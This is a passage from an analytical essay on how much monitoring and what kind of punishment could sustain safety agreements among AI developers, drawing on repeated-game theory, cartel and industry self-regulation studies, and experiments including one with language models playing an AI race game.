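These participants were told the payoffs and error rates, but AI developers would have to guess theirs, and could disagree about whether a finding was a false alarm even after seeing the same evidence. The sums at stake were also small, with participants in the Ohio experiment taking home between about $20 and $37.

The students also cooperated more than self-interest can explain. A score of 0.42 with a new partner every round means that many cooperated when nobody could punish them later. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute the high level partly to their choice of payoffs, which they designed to encourage cooperation. Companies under pressure from investors might show less goodwill. If so, the theoretical maximum would predict their cooperation under heavy noise better than the students' scores would.

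Frontier developers also have no practice games, unlike participants in the Ohio experiment. In that experiment, average scores were almost the same in every version at first and began to differ substantially only by the third game, as participants learned to cooperate where the evidence was good and to defect where it was poor. Developers' early behaviour under a new agreement may therefore reveal little about whether its monitoring is good enough, and cooperation could appear to work for some time before it fails.

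Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know what the firms could see. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, most such work uses data from the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In a 1994 analysis of these data, Ellison found that the railways behaved much more like a monopoly than earlier estimates had suggested. But the price wars he measured were too mild to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur in Green and Porter's equilibrium. The railways seem to have sustained a good deal of cooperation with punishments that were too weak in theory, while tolerating some cheating.

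## How the requirement changes with the number of developers

The railways' price wars hurt every member of the cartel, no matter which one had cut prices. Such joint punishment has some justification when there are only two developers, because a developer that did not commit a breach knows the other did, whereas with ten developers it would have nine suspects.

The effect of the number of developers depends on whether the evidence identifies individual developers. An individual signal, such as an inspector's report, identifies the developer responsible. An aggregate signal describes only the industry as a whole. If the industry's data centres together used more electricity than the agreed pace of development requires, somebody was probably racing, but the total would not show who.

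### When any incident ends cooperation

Suppose N developers have made an agreement. Each earns R per period while all cooperate, a lone defector earns T, and everyone earns P once cooperation has ended. Incidents become public, but nobody can trace them to a developer. In each period, a cooperating developer causes an incident with probability f and a defecting one with probability q, independently of the others. After any incident, all N developers defect forever.

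If everyone cooperates, the chance of at least one incident in a period is

F = 1 − (1−f)^N.

If one developer defects, this chance rises by

(q−f)(1−f)^(N−1).

The factor (1−f)^(N−1) is the chance that none of the others causes an incident. Only then does the developer's own conduct matter, because otherwise cooperation ends anyway. With F in place of the false alarm rate and this increase in place of q−f, the earlier condition becomes

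**q ≥ f + (T−R)(1−δ+δF) / (δ(R−P)(1−f)^(N−1)).**

Take the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05. For five developers, F is 0.226 and (1−f)⁴ is 0.815, so q must be at least 0.05 + (2 × 0.304)/(1.8 × 0.815), or 0.46. The same steps give the other rows (own calculation):

| Number of developers | Chance per period that a false alarm ends cooperation | Required q | Value of cooperating, per period |
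|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.27 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| 12 | 46% | no q suffices | – |

The required q in the first row is higher than the 0.21 in the previous section because that calculation left out false alarms about the other developer. As the group grows, false alarms become more frequent, so each developer has less to lose by defecting and its own restraint is less likely to save the agreement. If f were zero, the required q would be 0.11 for any number of developers.

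A larger group can do better by ignoring a single incident. If ten developers end cooperation only when two or more incidents occur in the same period, the required q falls from 0.86 to 0.71 and the value of cooperating rises from 1.43 to 2.13. For five developers, the same rule raises the required q from 0.46 to 0.83, because a second incident is so rare that the threat is a weak deterrent. With these payoffs and this δ, no rule that counts incidents in this way can sustain cooperation among more than 19 developers, even if every defection causes an incident (own calculation).

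### When findings name the developer

Now suppose that each finding names one developer and the others punish only that developer. The punished developer earns P from then on, and the rest continue as before. Each developer then faces the same calculation as in the previous section, whatever happens to the others. The required q is therefore 0.21 whether there are two developers, ten or a hundred, and the value of cooperating stays at 2.38.

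The total amount of monitoring still grows in proportion to the number of developers. Inspectors need ten times as many working days to achieve a q of 0.21 at each of ten companies as they do at one. But the ten companies can split the cost, so each company's share need not rise.

Identifying the developer that had an incident helps only if the punishment targets that developer. If ten developers learn which of them had an incident and all of them race in response, the required q is still 0.86. This matters for AI because racing is the punishment in both Gan's pause and Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. A race between two developers hurts the violator and one other party, but a race among ten also hurts eight developers that neither broke the agreement nor lost anything in particular from the breach. Fudenberg and Koh say that their result for firms that see immediately when a rival stops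 also holds for more than two firms, but that result involves no false alarms.

Selective punishments for an AI developer might include fines, compensation payments or exclusion from shared research. Kandori's labels also make punishment selective. Because some findings will be false, even selective punishments should be temporary.

### How much information a large group needs

These conclusions may depend on the simple rule that a fixed number of incidents ends cooperation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies the problem for any rule the players might use. It begins with a passage from David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not.

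One of the paper's examples shows why noise matters. In each period, a group sees a single yes-or-no signal of whether anyone defected. If players never make mistakes, this one bit can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because one defection always changes the signal. But if each player sometimes defects by accident, a large group will see the bad signal almost every time. One player's choice then hardly affects the signal, and the number of bits needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players.

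In Sugaya and Wolitzky's general model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome, such as an accident or no accident. Chance affects each outcome independently of the others, and the public signal depends only on the outcomes. They measure the information in the signal by its channel capacity C, which is the most the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes, whatever the players do. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units they use. A report with a separate entry for every developer can have a capacity that grows with the number of entries.

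Their result builds on the limit from their earlier work, which ties the gain from a deviation to how easily others can detect it. A player's action can affect the signal only through that player's outcome, so a deviation can be easy to detect only if the signal contains a lot of information about that outcome. When chance affects each player's outcome independently, the amounts of information about the individual outcomes add up to at most C. The average per player is therefore at most C/N, which limits how easily others can detect deviations on average.

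Putting these steps together, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium

average gain from deviating ≤ u × κ × √[ δC / ((1−δ)N) ], with κ = √2(1−2η)/η.

u is the range of payoffs in one period, and η is a lower limit on the probability of each individual outcome, whatever the player does. When (1−δ)N/C is large, the right-hand side is close to zero, so players can give up only a little, on average, by cooperating, and play is close to what a single round would produce. The inequality holds however the group distributes its information, even if only a trusted mediator saw the evidence and privately told each player what to do.

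### What the limit means for ten developers

With numbers for the AI industry, this formula does not rule out cooperation. For ten developers, δ = 0.9, η = 0.05, a payoff range of 5 and a single yes-or-no signal, κ is 25.5 and the limit on the average gain is about 100 (own calculation). The gain from defecting in the example is 2, and no gain could exceed 5. With a gain of 2 and the other values unchanged, the formula would rule out cooperation only if there were more than 25,000 developers.

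The theory offers AI developers guidance on the form of monitoring. If the industry adds members but relies on the same few aggregate figures, C stays roughly fixed and developers must be more patient. If each new member has its own record, C grows with N and the requirement need not change. Sugaya and Wolitzky place eBay and Airbnb ratings in the second category. This favours visible reputations, provided that the public record attributes conduct to the right developers.

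Monitoring every developer may also be unnecessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller, who is tempted to lower product quality, and many buyers, who have no reason to cheat. Watching the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, if only three of ten AI developers could gain much by breaking an agreement, monitors could concentrate on those three.

The assumption that luck affects each player independently is less likely to hold for AI developers. They buy similar chips and copy one another's methods, so an unexpected jump in efficiency could make all of them look as if they were racing. If players share their luck in groups of K, the formula holds with KC in place of C, which makes the limit even weaker. If all players share the same luck, the limit no longer tightens as the number of players grows.

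### Checking a few developers at random

A group with limited monitoring capacity can use random auditing, in which each player has the same chance of an audit in every period and the result becomes public. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in a large group, this is close to the best that any system with the same channel capacity can do. Cooperation is impossible when (1−δ)N/C is large, but random auditing can sustain it when (1−δ)N log(N)/C is small. The two expressions differ only by a factor of log N, which is about 2.3 for ten players.

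The proof uses strategies in which players behave as if each had an account. Good and bad audit results change the balance over many periods, and future play then settles it. Each balance depends only on evidence about its owner, so nobody can gain by making a rival look bad. The factor log N appears because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a run of bad luck too long for future play to settle.

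Suppose that an audit always uncovers a defection but wrongly finds against a cooperating developer 5 percent of the time, and that only the developer named in a finding suffers. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, each developer must face an audit with a probability of about 0.12 per period. Ten developers therefore need an average of 1.2 audits per period, and one audit per period is enough for up to eight (own calculation). Because each developer seldom faces an audit, false findings against it are rare, and the value of cooperating is 2.89 per period.

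The developers must not know in advance whose turn it is. An audit must also cover the whole period, since a check of one day's work in a year would miss most violations. Still, the example shows how a small inspectorate could monitor an industry far too large for it to watch all the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) similarly suggested that a large group providing a public good would do better to check a few people's contributions at random than to measure the total.

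### Why joint punishment fails in large groups

Sugaya and Wolitzky's strongest result covers equilibria in which all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war, or in which one part of the group always gains when the other loses. To sustain any significant cooperation in these equilibria, the effective horizon 1/(1−δ), which is 10 periods at δ = 0.9, must grow almost exponentially with the number of players. Better evidence does not help, even if it reveals every individual outcome.

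The reason lies in the best available rule for joint punishment, which is to punish everyone when the number of good outcomes falls below a threshold. One player's conduct affects whether the group is punished only if the others' outcomes leave the group exactly at the threshold. In a large group, this is much less likely than the group failing for reasons unrelated to that player. The group can raise the first probability relative to the second by choosing a threshold it will rarely miss. But to keep that ratio high enough as the group grows, it has to set the threshold so far below the expected number of good outcomes that failure becomes exponentially rare. Only an exponentially severe punishment would then deter anyone, and no punishment can take away more than all of a player's future payoffs.

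The next table gives the shortest effective horizon, in periods, that sustains cooperation under each of three systems, using the usual payoffs (own calculation). In all three, defection always leads to a bad outcome, and cooperation does so 5 percent of the time.

| Number of developers | All outcomes visible, only the named developer punished | One random audit per period, only the named developer punished | All outcomes visible, everyone punished together |
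|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | 57 | 48 |
| 100 | 2 | 112 | 281 |
| 200 | 2 | 223 | about 5,100 |

With ten developers, joint punishment can still work. It requires less patience than a single audit per period, because it uses evidence about all ten. The exponential growth becomes decisive only in groups far larger than the present AI industry. But even with ten developers, joint punishment requires three times as much patience as selective punishment with the same evidence. This comparison assumes that monitors never miss a defection, and the earlier table shows how much harder joint punishment becomes with ordinary evidence.

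Large groups that do cooperate seem to rely on selective punishment. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which Sugaya and Wolitzky use as an example, covers more than 7,000 producers and over 90 percent of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales, and producers who break the rules can face searches, fines, and the loss of their syrup and eventually their farms. But the government authorises this cartel, and no comparable authority would back an agreement among AI developers from several countries.

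### When each developer has a smaller share

So far, T, R and P have not changed with the number of developers. In a real market, more competitors usually means a smaller share for each, which changes these payoffs.

The effect is largest if the winner takes everything. Suppose that N cooperating developers divide a market equally, a defector captures all of it for one period, and developers earn nothing once punishment begins. The ratio (T−R)/(R−P) is then N−1. Even with no false alarms, the required q at δ = 0.9 is 0.11 for two developers, 0.44 for five and 1.00 for ten (own calculation). Sugaya and Wolitzky also note that their positive result for random auditing can fail if the gain from undercutting rivals grows with the number of firms.

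*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a less extreme case. In each round of its AI race, N teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. Safe teams have a speed of 1 and pay a cost c. Unsafe teams avoid this cost and have a speed s greater than 1. With probability p, monitors detect the unsafe teams, which then earn nothing that round, and the safe teams split the whole market.

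If all teams are safe, each earns b/N − c. A team that is the only unsafe one earns an average of

(1−p)sb / (N−1+s).

Being unsafe brings no gain in that round if this is no more than b/N − c, so

**p ≥ 1 − (1/N − c/b)(N−1+s)/s.**

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a safety cost of 5 percent of the whole market, the requirement rises steeply (own calculation):

| Number of teams | Market share of each team if all are safe | Safety cost as a share of its revenue | Market share of a lone unsafe team, if not found out | Required p |
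|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 27% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 14% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 100% | 7% | 100% |

Smaller shares raise the requirement mainly because each team's revenue shrinks while the cost of safety stays the same. Safety takes a tenth of a team's revenue when there are two teams and half when there are ten. Speed also brings a larger proportional gain when there are more teams, because an unsafe team takes customers from more competitors. An unsafe team raises its share by a fifth if it has one rival and by more than two fifths if it has nine.

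If safety instead cost every team 10 percent of its own revenue, the required p would be 25, 34 and 37 percent for two, five and ten teams, and would never exceed 40 percent. The amount of monitoring needed therefore depends heavily on which safety costs are fixed. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities probably costs a small developer about as much as a large one, while the cost of reviewing customers' use of it may grow with sales. If developers could share the fixed costs, for example by paying for a common set of tests, a crowded industry would need less monitoring.

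The calculation covers one round and leaves out the model by Han and colleagues' large prize for the team that finishes first, which makes safety less attractive, and its risk that an unsafe team loses everything in a setback, which makes safety more attractive. An unsafe team that is found out loses only its revenue for that round, so detection has almost no influence when the race is short and the prize dominates.

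In such short races, all teams would be better off safe if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent at a speed advantage of 1.5, whatever the number of teams. But when successful strategies spread by imitation, safety wins out only above

1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

This limit is 78 percent for two teams and 94 percent for five. For ten it would be about 98 percent (own calculation). With more teams, there is a wider range in which unsafe development spreads and leaves every team worse off, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

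In long races, where revenue matters more than the prize, mutual safety itself becomes less attractive to the teams as their number grows. Without monitoring, safe development is better for the group only if the probability of a setback exceeds Nc/b. At the safety cost above, that threshold is 10 percent for two teams and 50 percent for ten. These comparisons count only the teams' own earnings, not harm to everyone else.

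Under the model, rivals also appear to have less reason to watch one another in a crowded market. If monitoring exposes the only unsafe team in a two-team race, the other team gains 60 percent of the market. In a ten-team race, each of the nine safe teams gains only 1.6 percent (own calculation), so each would rather let another pay for the investigation. An industry with many developers may therefore need an inspectorate with its own budget, even if a developer with only one rival would find it worthwhile to investigate.

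### Experiments on group size

Laboratory evidence on group size is mixed, partly because experiments differ in what players can see and whom they can punish. In *Money and trust among strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013), participants could repeatedly help an anonymous partner, who changed over time. Helpers benefited only if some other stranger later returned the favour. Larger groups cooperated less, although neither the monitoring nor the payoffs from cooperation changed with group size.

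In theory, every group could have reached full cooperation by refusing help after someone else had refused it. Camera and colleagues report that this was especially hard in large groups. Since monitoring did not get worse, the decline in cooperation suggests that group size alone can weaken trust. A participant who helps must expect enough others to follow the same unwritten rule, which is harder to believe in a large group.

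The researchers also ran versions in which participants could exchange tokens with no value of their own for help. A token can serve as a simple record that its holder has helped someone. In the evolutionary model Camera and colleagues built to explain their results, cooperation among people who behave differently from one another is stable with tokens and collapses without them.

A later experiment by Bigoni, Camera and Casari, in *Partners or Strangers?*, let participants choose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers in which they could earn more. Without a monetary system, participants were reluctant to join the larger groups, and cooperation collapsed when they did. This changed only when a stable monetary system emerged from the participants' own choices.

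Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing free-riders*, found more hopeful evidence about cooperation in large groups. Participants could contribute to something that benefited their whole group and could punish members who contributed too little. Large groups contributed no less than small ones, because punishment did not fall much as groups grew. But contributions fell when Carpenter made it harder for members to monitor each other.

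The contrast fits the distinction between individual and aggregate signals. Increasing group size did little harm to cooperation when members could see who had failed to contribute and punish that person, but it did a lot when anonymous strangers could respond only by withholding help from other strangers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether participants kept the same partners. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider it a new prediction, not yet tested in experiments, that large groups sustain cooperation better by punishing individuals than by punishing everyone.

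AI developers resemble Carpenter's groups more than anonymous strangers, because they are identifiable and each can follow what the others release. Unlike Carpenter's participants, however, a developer cannot directly lower a rival's earnings, and it may fear that trying to punish a rival will provoke retaliation or a lawsuit.

### Language models in races of three to five

A recent study put more than two companies into an AI race, with language models making the decisions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, adapted the experimental game of Fernández Domingos and Han, using the rule by Han and colleagues for dividing the market. In the races with three to five companies, copies of a single model played all the companies. The researchers used two small OpenAI models, and the table shows how often each chose unsafe development:

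| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, and the difference between the two models was far larger than any effect of group size. The results cover 180 races and 6,120 decisions, but only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

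Pham and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an effect of group size alone, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed too. Safety cost a quarter of the whole market in their game, so when every company was safe, each earned 0.33 per round in races of three, earned nothing in races of four, and lost 0.2 in races of five, before any final prize (own calculation). The study also had no matching set of races with two companies.

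The models may not have understood the game well either. When tested, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Wording also strongly influenced play. In additional races where the prompt described each company's executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 3 percent of the time when the executive was described as cautious and about 99 percent when the executive was described as bold.

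A more basic limit for studying monitoring is that every player saw all the choices made in the previous round. Detection was certain and there were no false alarms, so the game cannot show how much monitoring firms need or how that amount changes with the number of firms. The models' choices also cannot stand in for those of a company whose managers answer to investors, employ lawyers and can talk to their rivals before deciding.

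## Whether a damaged reputation costs a firm enough

The games and formulas so far fixed what a developer loses after a finding. In practice, that loss depends on what customers, rivals, employees and governments do, and on how long they remember. Suppose a defection is worth 1 to a developer, the chance of a finding is 50 percent and δ is 0.9. If the damage is permanent, a loss of 0.22 per period after a finding is enough to deter the defection. The loss must be 0.54 per period if everyone forgets after five periods, and 2.22 if they forget after one (own calculation).

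Researchers have measured what exposure did to firms in several older industries, where the records are longer than in AI.

### A pledge without penalties

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. People who lived away from the plants hardly distinguished one company from another, so the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, damaged every company's reputation.

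The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

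King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the US government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme.

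Members reduced their emissions relative to similar facilities more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the programme may not have worsened its members' performance. But they found no evidence that it improved it, and firms that joined late did not significantly change their performance afterwards. The programme had also attracted firms that were dirtier than others in their sector.

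The industry as a whole did improve faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. Membership could then have served as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad performers look alike. A safety pledge could have the same effect if every AI developer signed it but none let outsiders check compliance. The public record would then be less informative than before the pledge.

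The study has limits. Toxic emissions were only one of the programme's concerns, and the statistical models explained little of the variation between firms, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a factory installs new equipment. By 2002, the programme also had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. So pressure on the whole industry may have worked to some extent, even though the pledge had no measurable effect on the firms that made it.

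### Inspectors who can call the regulator

American nuclear power companies also share a reputation, and an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates its members' plants (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). King and Lenox cite Rees's detailed 1994 study of this system and contrast the system with Responsible Care. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

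INPO's findings could therefore harm a company far more than by embarrassing it in front of its peers. There were only two referrals, but the possibility of a third may have influenced how companies responded to ordinary criticism. Companies also had an unusual incentive to watch the weakest among them, since an accident at one could hurt the rest.

Even so, finding a problem did not always lead to a quick remedy. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local group Three Mile Island Alert, records that an INPO evaluation of the Pennsylvania plant in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. The following year, a government inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls but charged no violation.

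INPO's contribution to nuclear safety is also hard to determine. The interview published by the American Nuclear Society describes the industry's improvement over 40 years as remarkable but attributes most of it to the companies' own staff. Nearly every American plant came under the same system, so researchers have no obvious group of non-members to compare with members, like the one King and Lenox used for chemicals.

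### A grade in the window

Restaurants offer a clearer test of publicity. Los Angeles County had inspected their hygiene for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within two months, the county had an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window. Cities adopted the rule at different times, but inspectors issued grades even in cities that had not yet adopted it.

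*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with confidential tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants displayed grade cards, their revenue did not respond to their hygiene scores. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Scores rose almost as much where display was still voluntary, although restaurants there may have expected it to become compulsory soon.

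Before the grades, reputation gave restaurants only a weak incentive to stay clean. Jin and Leslie (2009) found in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* that restaurants had more reason to stay clean if they belonged to a chain or had many repeat customers. But franchised restaurants tended to free-ride on the chain's name. A franchise owner keeps whatever they save on cleaning, while the whole chain shares the damage to its reputation. AI developers are in a similar position when the public blames "AI companies" for an incident at one of them.

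The 5 percent difference is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Inspectors visited about twice a year, so a B typically cost a restaurant 5 percent of its revenue for half a year, or 2.5 percent of annual revenue. A restaurant that could save more than that by neglecting hygiene between two visits would profit even if inspectors always noticed. The loss in profit is smaller still, because a restaurant that serves fewer meals also spends less. Grades still improved hygiene because many improvements are cheap.

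Researchers dispute whether the grades made anyone healthier. Jin and Leslie originally found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argue that the finding does not hold up with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California in the years before grading began, and illness then fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their rules. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same main title, defend their result when the comparison is with the rest of California as a whole, but they too find no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California.

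New York City's experience is more favourable to grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Firestone and Hedberg, who found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent per year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced grades. The timing is consistent with grades having helped, though other changes in the city could have contributed.

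The original Los Angeles result was fragile because it depended on rare events, and the same problem would arise with AI. As Ho and colleagues point out, a small number of outbreaks accounted for the vast majority of hospital admissions, so a short period of observation could easily produce a false result, and more careful methods could miss even a large effect. Serious AI accidents would probably be even rarer, so a few years without one would reveal little about whether reputation was making developers more careful. Researchers would have to study the developers' conduct instead.

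### How cartels treat cheats

Cartel members have to discipline one another, unlike restaurants, which face pressure from customers. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The median cartel lasted seven years. Four in five exchanged figures on sales, production or prices to check on their members, and some paid outsiders to do this checking. Makers of insulated pipes had auditors certify their sales, and cartonboard producers sent their figures to a company in Zurich, which returned industry totals.

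Almost all the cartels threatened to retaliate against cheats, but only 19 percent are known to have done so. A third had instead agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that had sold too much by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. This compensated the others without anyone having to prove cheating.

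Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up on their own, while those that retaliated were significantly more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because Levenstein and Suslow found that it often reflected deeper disagreements about prices and market shares. But it rarely saved a cartel in trouble. Many cartels tolerated a little cheating or punished it lightly, which most models do not allow for.

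Other findings fit the theory better. A cartel was more likely to collapse when one member earned too little to cover the interest on its debts, which is what we would expect if firms close to bankruptcy care little about the future. An AI developer that urgently needs money might likewise care little about its reputation in five years. The number of members had no measurable effect on a cartel's survival. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, and most were about as small as the frontier AI industry.

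All 81 cartels were caught, so they may not be typical of cartels in general. But *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier survey that draws on many other samples, also concludes that successful cartels prefer investing in monitoring to fighting price wars. New competitors and failed bargaining ended cartels more often than cheating did. An agreement among AI developers could fail for the same reasons, if a newcomer stayed outside it or if members could no longer agree on a fair pace.

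The four industries differed in how they identified offenders and what happened next:

| Industry | Did findings name the firm? | Who checked? | What could a bad finding cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (Responsible Care, 1990s) | Only in the firm's own report to the association | The firm itself | Pressure from other members |
| Nuclear power | Yes, though mostly not in public | An industry institute, backed by a regulator | A shutdown |
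| Los Angeles restaurants | Yes, in the window | County inspectors | About 5 percent of revenue |
| Cartels | Often, through shared sales figures | Members, trade associations or auditors | Compensation or, less often, a price war |

Self-assessment with no penalty is the only arrangement here where researchers looked for an improvement in conduct and found none. The restaurants come closest to showing that publicity can be enough, but there an inspector produced the information and a law required that customers be shown it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King draws a similar lesson about self-regulation more widely, writing that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

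### Who will report a breach

A developer's employees, partners and rivals are often best placed to notice its breach, but they may lose something by reporting it. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, tested how much such a loss matters. Their 360 participants played in groups of eight and were randomly paired with a new partner from the group each round. After each round, the game had a 5 percent chance of ending. Kamei and Nesterov (2020), in the working paper *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give the payoffs as 30 for defecting alone, 25 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection and 5 for cooperating alone.

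After each round, participants could report what their partner had done. Reporting was free in some sessions and cost one point, worth less than a penny, in others. The report went either only to the partner's next partner or into a record that all later partners could see.

| Who saw the report | Cost of reporting | Share of actions reported | Cooperation over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports possible | – | – | about 35% |
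| Next partner only | none | 72% | 50% |
| Next partner only | 1 point | 21% | not significantly higher than without reports |
| All later partners | none | 78% | 58% |
| All later partners | 1 point | 28% | significantly higher than without reports |

The tiny fee eliminated most of the reports. Without a lasting record, it also eliminated most of the benefit to cooperation. When there was a lasting record, participants took several games to learn to use the sparse information but eventually cooperated about as much as those who could report for free.

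The simple threshold from the beginning helps explain why. Suppose that everyone cooperates unless a report shows that their partner has defected. A defection gains 5 points. If only the next partner hears of it, the defector loses 15 points in a single round, so deterring defection requires at least a 35 percent chance of a report. If all later partners hear of it and never cooperate with the defector again, a 2 percent chance is enough (own calculation). When reporting had a cost and reached only one partner, participants who had cooperated reported 39 percent of defectors, barely above the required 35 percent even if everyone acts on the reports. With a lasting record, they reported 56 percent, far above the required 2 percent.

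Defectors were much less willing than cooperators to pay for a report, whatever their partner had done. A community therefore gets less information when it has few cooperative members. Reporting also encouraged more reporting. When each report cost a point and went only to the next partner, participants who had received one were about 17 percentage points more likely to send one.

The experiment guaranteed that every report was true. That guarantee matters more for AI developers, who could gain customers by accusing a rival, than for students, who seldom lie in similar experiments. Reporting was also cheap, at a fifteenth of what cooperation was worth. In an earlier experiment by Camera and Casari, which Kamei and Nesterov discuss, it cost a sixth and did not improve cooperation, even though reports stayed visible for up to six rounds. An engineer who reports a skipped test may lose a career,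 which is a far greater loss relative to the benefit.

Rewards can make firms more willing to report each other. In 1993, the US Department of Justice began promising automatic amnesty to the first cartel member that came forward before an investigation. An official quoted by Levenstein and Suslow said applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. But firms reported when it suited them. Rhône-Poulenc, a French company already under indictment for its part in the vitamins cartel, gave the authorities evidence about a second cartel, which a growing outside competitor had made unprofitable. It did not mention a third, whose two members controlled the entire world market. A reward for reporting breaches among AI developers would probably work best where restraint had already begun to fail.

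### What punishment would look like for an AI developer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

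The reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. If rivals carry on, a pause by one company may badly hurt that company and make the world little safer. The objection is that the company is now free to continue in the situation where the pledge would have mattered most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are dangerous because the leader has no room for precautions. A pledge that depends on having a lead offers rivals little reassurance in such a race.

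Anthropic changed its policy openly, so detection was certain even without an inspector, and the only uncertainty was whether anyone would penalize the company. The case separates the two parts of deterrence, detection and punishment. The policy also differed from an agreement with other developers, because Anthropic could publicly rewrite it and no other developer had promised anything in return.

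Revenue is a poor measure of whether customers punish developers. According to press reports, it kept rising at leading developers after the security incidents of 2026, but these figures are unaudited and don't show how much more the companies would have earned without the incidents. In a fast-growing market, even a substantial punishment would be hard to see. If a developer's revenue doubles every year, a permanent loss of 5 percent, the difference between an A and a B grade for a restaurant, sets it back by only 27 days of growth (own calculation).

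The same arithmetic shows that such a punishment would be weak. If skipping a test brought all of this developer's future revenue forward by one month, its revenue would be about 6 percent higher at every date than if it had run the test. Even if everyone found out immediately and it permanently lost 5 percent of its business, it would still earn slightly more. A slower-growing company would gain less from the same month and have more reason to protect its reputation.

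A better test would compare similar customers of an affected and an unaffected developer before and after an incident, much as Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after they received grades. It could also compare the two developers' job applications and resignations. Investors are harder to study this way because a fall in a company's value could reflect disapproval of its conduct or doubts about its technology.

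### Rivals, customers or governments

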